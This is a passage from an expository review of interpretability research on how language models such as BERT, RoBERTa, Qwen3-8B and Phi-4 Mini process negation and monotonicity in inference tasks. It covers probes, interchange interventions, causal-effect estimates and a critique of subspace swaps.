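The newest models have had no comparable test of entailment, but they have had one of simpler tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4% (Faisal 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

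Most of this drop is again probably arithmetic. If the stricter score requires four correct answers, as its name "family pass^4" suggests, independent errors would lower 96% to 85% and 98% to 92%. The five models' published scores range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model from the first half of 2026 had got wrong at least once in four tries, so failure rates on ordinary easy questions should be lower.

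Errors in visual perception, which have nothing to do with entailment, caused about 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much more on text than on images. These results suggest that the best models of late 2026 rarely fail on simple text, but they don't show whether those models would reverse an inference correctly under "no" or "few".

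## Probes and interventions inside the models

After retraining, BERT scored 90.0% on MoNLI's negated pairs, which used nouns absent from the retraining data. It could have produced these labels in at least two ways. It might compute which noun is more general and then reverse the result because of "not", or it might map the two nouns and "not" directly to a label without computing the relation between the nouns. Both methods can give the same label for every pair, so the labels alone can't distinguish them. Researchers therefore examine the vectors that the network computes between its input and its output. Probes test what information these vectors contain, and interventions test whether changing the vectors changes the label.

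### Probing for monotonicity

Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, built the NLI-XY dataset. They took contexts from MED and HELP, such as "I did not eat any ___ for breakfast", and filled the gap with pairs of nouns or noun phrases, most of them from MoNLI. Some of the resulting sentences are strange. For instance, one valid inference goes from not swimming "in a person" to not swimming in "an Irishman". But the correct label always follows from the monotonicity of the context and the relation between the nouns, so researchers can probe for each property separately.

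The probes were linear classifiers, which multiply each number in a vector by a learned weight and add up the results. They took as input the network's last-layer vectors for the two inserted nouns. A noun's vector depends on the words around it, so it can also carry information about the context.

A probe can score well by memorising its training examples, even if the vectors contain nothing of interest. In some earlier experiments, probes did as well on random vectors as on a network's own. Researchers check for this with a control task, in which they train the same kind of probe on random labels. For monotonicity, they gave each context a random label, which all pairs with that context shared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 84% on monotonicity and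 50% on the random labels has a selectivity of 34 points, but if it also scores 80% on the random labels, the 84% is little evidence that the vectors encode monotonicity.

Rozanova and colleagues trained 20 probes of varying complexity for each property and reported the accuracy of the most selective one. The table compares these accuracies, in percent, with the networks' scores on inference. Always giving the most common answer would score 51% on monotonicity and 40% on the noun relation.

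| Network | Probe for monotonicity | Probe for noun relation | Inference, MED | Inference, NLI-XY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 59 | 84 | 46.1 | 59.0 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI and HELP | 84 | 76 | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| BART, MultiNLI | 70 | 64 | 46.5 | 60.6 |
| BART, MultiNLI and HELP | 73 | 70 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| BERT, SNLI | 73 | 51 | 49.4 | 49.1 |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 73 | 51 | 46.1 | 44.8 |

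RoBERTa's results suggest that training on MultiNLI left it with good information about the nouns but little about the direction of the context, and that training on HELP added the missing information. Rozanova and colleagues conclude that monotonicity information is notably weak in popular NLI models, and that models with stronger monotonicity information perform better at inference.

BART is an exception. Its score on MED rose by 31 points after training on HELP, but the probe's accuracy rose by only three. The monotonicity information must have been almost as easy to read before the training as after it, so BART seems mainly to have learned to use information it already had.

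Probe accuracy also depends on which vector the probe reads. In a later study of the same RoBERTa model, probes read the vector for the start-of-input token, which the model uses for its final prediction. They predicted monotonicity with 75% accuracy before training on HELP and 88% after it. The 59% therefore understates how available this information was.

### Why a readable property may go unused

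A network's vectors contain a great deal of information, much of which its last layers may not use. Some of this information may be left over from pretraining. A probe learns its own weights, so it can detect a property that the network's final classifier gives no weight to.

One way to check whether a network uses a property is to delete that property from the network's vectors. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used from the vectors, and repeated this until new probes did no better than always giving the same answer. They then passed the altered vectors to the network's final classifier. If the network uses the property, its accuracy should fall.

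RoBERTa trained on HELP scored 79.8% on NLI-XY. Deleting information about monotonicity lowered its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, deleting information about the noun relation raised it by 0.1, and deleting both raised it by 0.3. Such small changes would usually suggest that RoBERTa uses neither property, even though the correct label depends only on these two.

Deleting the directions that predict the correct label lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, so the deletion must have left usable information about the label behind. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that it removed too few of the vector's many dimensions and that the rest held the same information. RoBERTa's final classifier also includes a nonlinear step, so it may use information that a linear probe can't detect. Only one of the five networks in the study lost much accuracy, 16.5 points, when its label directions were deleted.

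The reverse method, which keeps only the directions found by the probes, was more informative. Accuracy rose steeply as the researchers restored the directions for the noun relation, but the directions for monotonicity didn't clearly beat randomly chosen ones. Random directions are an unreliable baseline, though, because three of them sometimes matched the full network, while other choices did much worse. These results are some evidence that the final classifier uses the noun relation, but they don't show whether it uses monotonicity.

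### Swapping one vector in BERT

Geiger and colleagues used an interchange intervention, which replaces information instead of deleting it. They first wrote down the method that BERT might be using, as an algorithm called INFER:

1. Find the relation between the two nouns, which is forward if the hypothesis has the more general noun and reverse if it has the more specific one.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse that relation.
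3. Answer "entailment" if the result is forward and "neutral" if it is reverse.

INFER has one intermediate variable, the relation found in the first step. If BERT works like INFER, one of its vectors should serve as this variable. Copying that vector from one example to another should then have the same effect as copying the variable in INFER.

Suppose that the first example has a negated premise about "trees" and a hypothesis about "elms", and that the second has an affirmative premise about "pugs" and a hypothesis about "dogs". The algorithm predicts the effect of a swap as follows:

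| Example | Relation | Contains "not" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trees" → "elms" | reverse | yes | entailment |
| "pugs" → "dogs" | forward | no | entailment |
| "trees" → "elms", with the relation from "pugs" → "dogs" | forward | yes | neutral |

Both original examples are labeled "entailment", so a vector that encoded only the second example's final label would leave the prediction unchanged. A change to "neutral" suggests that the vector encodes the relation between the nouns and that BERT applies "not" to it afterwards.

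Geiger and colleagues considered the two nouns and the marker at the start of the input in each of BERT's 12 layers, which gave 36 locations. Probing hardly narrowed these down, because probes could decode the noun relation at 34 of them and the final label at 32, with high selectivity. Testing every pair of examples at every location would have taken nearly 300 million swaps, so they tried a random sample and picked the most promising location, the hypothesis noun in the third layer. There they ran about 7 million swaps, one for each ordered pair of MoNLI's 2,678 examples.

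They then looked for groups of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the verdict that INFER predicts. Each group had to contain both relations, because a swap between two examples with the same relation should change nothing, and a vector with no influence would pass that test. The largest group had 98 examples, so all 9,506 swaps between different examples in it gave the predicted verdict. Three other groups had 63, 47 and 37 examples.

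If each swap had a random effect, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be below one in a hundred million. This comparison overstates the evidence, since swaps with the same nouns probably tend to succeed or fail together, and the group of 98 involves only 13 of MoNLI's 69 more specific nouns. Still, chance is a very unlikely explanation for a group this large.

Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT "partially" embeds a theory of how word relations and negation interact. For the examples in these groups, one vector acts as a record of which noun is more general, and replacing it has the effect on BERT's answer that the algorithm predicts. One would expect this if BERT had learned the relation instead of a label for each combination of words. The finding applies to BERT after training on negated MoNLI pairs, so it is little evidence about the BERT that scored 2.2%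 before that training.

The 98 examples are 3.7% of MoNLI, but BERT may follow INFER more often than that, because a single failed swap between two examples prevents them from being in the same group. If nine in ten pairs of examples passed the test and the failures were scattered at random, the largest group would have only about 85 examples. The real failures are probably not random, but the overall share of successful swaps would have been more useful than the size of the largest group.

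The search could have missed larger groups for other reasons too. It covered only one of the 36 locations in full, and BERT may store the relation in different places for different sentences. A whole vector also carries other information about the noun, which could affect the model's prediction when the vector is moved to a new sentence. The program that looked for groups removed examples one at a time and was not guaranteed to find the largest group.

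*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, a 2021 follow-up, applied the same kind of test to a harder dataset whose sentences contain several quantifiers. It found that a BERT-based model carried out parts of a natural-logic procedure on this dataset too.

### Estimating causal effects by changing the sentences

Researchers can also intervene on the input. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, replaced either the context or the pair of nouns in NLI-XY examples and counted how often the verdict changed. Some replacements change the correct label and others don't, which gives two measures:

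- wanted effect = the share of replacements that change the verdict, among those that should
- unwanted effect = the share of replacements that change the verdict, among those that shouldn't

For example, "You can't live without fruit" does not entail "You can't live without strawberries". Putting the same nouns into "All ___ study English" makes the inference valid, though the sentences are odd, so the model's verdict should change. "There are no students yet" does entail "There are no first-year students yet", and replacing the nouns with "people" and "women" keeps the inference valid, so the verdict should stay the same.

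A perfect model would have a wanted effect of 100% and an unwanted effect of 0%. Random guessing between "entailment" and "non-entailment" would give 50% for both. The table shows results for six models. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas based each figure on between 14,000 and 26,000 replacements.

| Model and training data | Context, wanted | Context, unwanted | Nouns, wanted | Nouns, unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
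| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 8.1 | 10.7 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI and HELP | 82.8 | 16.3 | 75.4 | 27.6 |
| BART, MultiNLI | 13.0 | 13.6 | 61.8 | 34.2 |
| BART, MultiNLI and HELP | 79.1 | 18.9 | 76.6 | 26.8 |
| RoBERTa, four general corpora | 9.3 | 9.3 | 68.2 | 29.4 |
| InfoBERT, three general corpora | 17.6 | 12.7 | 67.4 | 29.1 |

RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI almost never changed its prediction when the context changed, whether or not the correct answer changed. An earlier version of the study, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023), suggests that such models rely on the relation between the nouns, whatever the context. That is probably the main pattern, but it isn't reliable, since replacing the nouns with others in the same relation changed RoBERTa's prediction about a third of the time.

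RoBERTa was as insensitive to context after training on four general NLI corpora as after training on one, while training on HELP raised the desired effect of context tenfold. This favours distribution shift as the explanation, since the amount of data mattered much less than whether it contained the relevant inferences. However, training on HELP also lowered RoBERTa's two-label accuracy on MultiNLI from 94% to 67%, about what it would score by always answering "non-entailment".

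These estimates are causal because the researchers control what changes, but the estimates don't show the steps inside the network. A network that reversed its answer whenever it saw a negative word would also have a large wanted effect. The study also includes a BERT trained on SNLI, which had a wanted effect of 46.8% and an unwanted effect of 41.2% for contexts. Both are close to what guessing would produce, perhaps because of the same setup problem as in the retraining experiments.

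### Matching events and comparing polarity

Doan and colleagues moved from fine-tuned models to two prompted ones, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, an open model from Microsoft. Each prompt contained three statements and a claim to judge against them. The Polarity Composition Hypothesis is their proposal for how a model does this. It uses two variables:

- Event matching, m, is 1 if a statement and the claim have the same subject, verb and object, and 0 otherwise.
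- Relative polarity, ρ, is +1 if the statement and the claim are both affirmative or both negated, and −1 if only one is negated.

For each statement, the model multiplies the two:

r = m × ρ

The results for all the statements are then added. A total of +1 means "true", −1 means "false" and 0 means "cannot be determined". If the claim is "John visited PlaceA", then "John did not visit PlaceA" has m = 1 and ρ = −1, so the claim is false. If the claim is "John visited PlaceB", then m = 0, and the "not" in the statement has no effect. The proposal assumes that at most one statement matches the claim.

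Swapping whole vectors would have moved too much other information, so Doan and colleagues searched for a small part of the vector to swap. Let h(base) be the vector for the prompt that they alter and h(source) the vector for the prompt that they copy from. The new vector is:

h(new) = h(base) + BBᵀ(h(source) − h(base))

B is a matrix of 64 directions, which span a small subspace of a space with thousands of dimensions. Multiplying the difference by BBᵀ keeps only the part that lies in this subspace. Training adjusts B until the swaps produce the predicted answers, while the language model stays fixed. Doan and colleagues trained each subspace on 700 events and tested it on 150 others.

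A subspace could pass a simple test by carrying the source's answer instead of the intended variable, so the researchers included cases where the two would have different effects. In one case, the statement and the claim in the source both have the opposite polarity from those in the base. The two prompts therefore have the same correct answer, but copying only the claim's polarity into the base should reverse the base's answer. The table shows the lowest accuracy in any of these tests, at the last word of the claim and at the point where the model answers.

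| Variable | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the claim | 77.0 | 88.1 | 52.4 | 13.3 |
| Polarity of the statement | 68.3 | 70.2 | 41.7 | 15.3 |
| Relative polarity | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Event matching | 88.4 | 90.7 | 68.9 | 62.9 |

The separate polarities were easiest to control at the end of the claim and much harder at the answer, which suggests that the models first represent each polarity and then combine them. The near-perfect scores for relative polarity are less impressive. When a statement matches the claim, a relative polarity of +1 always means "true" and −1 always means "false", so a subspace that held only the model's decision would get the same scores, as Doan and colleagues acknowledge.

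Replacing the values in the relative-polarity subspace with values from random prompts lowered accuracy by 50 to 64 points more than doing the same to a random subspace of equal size. The answers therefore depend heavily on what the subspace contains. The next test checks whether it contains relative polarity.

### Failure to transfer between contexts

If the subspace holds relative polarity, a value of +1 should have the same effect whichever prompt it comes from. Doan and colleagues copied values into prompts with a matching statement, some from other such prompts and some from prompts where the corresponding statement didn't match. The table shows how often the model gave the predicted answer for swaps at the end of the claim.

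| Source of the copied value | Predicted effect | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, same relative polarity | answer stays | 85.5 | 98.4 |
| Matching, opposite relative polarity | answer reverses | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Non-matching, same relative polarity | answer stays | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| Non-matching, opposite relative polarity | answer reverses | 99.6 | 99.9 |

Values from non-matching prompts nearly always changed the answer, even when the relative polarity was the same, so the 99.9% in the last row is not evidence that relative polarity transfers. Qwen3-8B may compute relative polarity only for matching events, since it isn't needed otherwise, or may store it differently when the events don't match.

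The training procedure may also have produced this result. A fifth of the training examples copied a value from a non-matching prompt, always with the opposite relative polarity, so the required response was to reverse the answer. The search could succeed on these examples by finding directions that reverse the answer whenever the source doesn't match. Training on non-matching sources with the same relative polarity would have penalised such directions, but Doan and colleagues didn't include any.

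The same problem affects their test of whether the two variables work together. Starting from prompts with no matching statement, they copied event matching from one source and relative polarity from another, non-matching source. With both swaps, Qwen3-8B gave the predicted answer in 92.3% of cases where that answer was "false" and 98.5% where it was "true". For Phi-4 Mini, the figures were 62.8% and 92.3%. Either swap alone produced the predicted answer in at most 12.5% of cases.

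Switching on event matching alone should make a model answer according to the prompt's own relative polarity, and in the earlier tests models did so at least 88% of the time. In the combined test, switching on event matching alone almost never produced the predicted answer. The prompts' own relative polarity must therefore nearly always have been the opposite of the predicted one, so a second swap that only reversed the answer would also have passed the test. The combined test shows that the two subspaces interact, but it is weak evidence that the second one carries relative polarity.

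### Results on other negations and on MultiNLI

The relative-polarity subspace also worked well with other forms of negation, so it doesn't depend on the word "not" itself. The researchers trained it only on "did not", but copying a value from a "did not" prompt had the predicted effect at least 98% of the time in prompts with "never", "failed to" or "it is not the case that".

Doan and colleagues tested models on natural text using 155 sets of four items from MultiNLI. The items in a set differ only in whether the premise, the hypothesis, both or neither are negated, and the correct answers follow the pattern that the research hypothesis predicts. Qwen3-8B judged 80.2% of the items correctly but got all four right in only 54.8% of the sets. If its errors were independent, it would have got all four right in about 41% of the sets (0.802⁴), so its errors tended to fall in the same sets. Phi-4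 Mini got 54.8% of the items and 18.1% of the sets right.

On natural text, copying the opposite relative polarity at the answer still shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" in the predicted direction in 91.4% of cases, but copying it at the end of the claim did so in only 41.4%. It therefore seems to be mostly the model's decision that transfers to natural text, and the evidence for the earlier comparison step is much weaker there. Copying event matching at the answer from a matching prompt made Qwen3-8B give a definite answer in only 63.9% of the cases where it should have.

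The hypothesis covers only simple denials. Given "No one visited PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceA", it predicts "cannot be determined" because the subjects differ, but the correct answer is "false". To handle "no one", a model would need the kind of quantifier reasoning that monotonicity tests measure.

### Competing processes within one model

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied a different task, completing phrases such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They compared the probabilities that models gave to one correct and one incorrect answer on 648 pairs of prompts, with and without negation. Six open models got 92% to 97% right without negation but only 45% to 58% with it.

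Adding "not" shifted these models' balance between the two answers in the right direction for at least 95% of the prompts, but often not far enough. Zhou and colleagues infer that the models contain one process that handles negation correctly and another that overrides the first. The shift alone is weak evidence for this, because a model that only became less certain after "not" would show the same shift.

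Their interventions are stronger evidence. They blocked attention, the step that moves information from one word's position to another's, at the last word of the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, blocking it around layer 14 of 32 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while blocking it around layer 17 improved accuracy. In a separate test, blocking attention from a chosen layer through the last one raised Llama's accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8% and Mistral 7B's from 45.2% to 65.9%. They chose the best layer using the same prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so the late layers can't be the only problem.

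Zhou and colleagues also asked whether the models suppress the negated idea or construct a new one. After "not" and "gas", the middle layers promoted the word "solid", which suggests construction. They found at least one such word for over 80% of prompts, and signs of suppression for over 30%. The standard was loose because one related word among the top ten in any of nine layers was enough, and another language model judged which words were related. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examines more forms of negation and whether models replace the original idea or keep and revise it.

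A Qwen3 model scored 55.7% on Zhou and colleagues' negated prompts, while Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect on Doan and colleagues' statements, possibly because the tasks differ. Doan and colleagues' task only requires the model to compare two given sentences. Zhou and colleagues' task requires it to find something outside the category it has just read about, and reading "amphibian" makes "frog" more likely. This resembles the word-overlap shortcut in NLI, where familiar associations compete with the meaning of the sentence. In another model, OLMo 2, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in pretraining and then partly recovered, which suggests that the competition begins then.

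### Can a learned subspace create the effect?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping a subspace can change a model's output as predicted even though the model doesn't normally use that subspace. The swap can instead activate what they call a dormant parallel pathway. A network with only three internal numbers can illustrate the problem:

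- a equals the input, but nothing later in the network uses it.
- b is always 0 in normal operation, though the output would respond to it.
- c equals the input, and the network uses it.

Let the output be c + 2b. An input of −1 gives the state (a, b, c) = (−1, 0, −1) and an output of −1. An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. If we replace only the first state's component along the direction that changes a and b equally with the second state's component, the first state becomes (0, 1, −1) and the output becomes −1 + 2 = 1.

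The swap has changed the output just as a change of input would, although c, the only number the network normally uses, is still −1. A search for directions that give the predicted output could easily find this one. The direction combines a number that varies with the input but has no effect on the output and a number that affects the output but never varies. Swapping either number alone would do nothing, so testing them separately would expose the problem.

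Makelov and colleagues conclude only that researchers who use subspace swaps need further evidence that the network normally uses the subspace, not that the swaps are useless. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published a reply to their arguments in 2024. A direction that mixes active and inactive parts isn't always misleading. If a network spreads a property over many dimensions, a good subspace could include some that later layers ignore.

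As precautions, Doan and colleagues kept each subspace fixed after training, tested it on new events and other forms of negation, and checked whether it carried some other variable. But a dormant pathway could pass the first two checks, because it is part of the network and would also be present for new sentences. It could also pass the test with random values, since putting random values into the misleading direction above disrupts the output too. The unexplained reversals with non-matching sources are a reason to take this objection seriously for relative polarity. The evidence for event matching is better, since its tests included sources whose own answer was the opposite of the predicted one.

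This objection applies less to Geiger and colleagues' swaps in BERT, because they copied whole vectors that BERT had computed for real sentences and didn't train any directions to produce the predicted verdicts. But a whole vector also carries everything else about the noun, which may be one reason why their largest group had only 98 examples.
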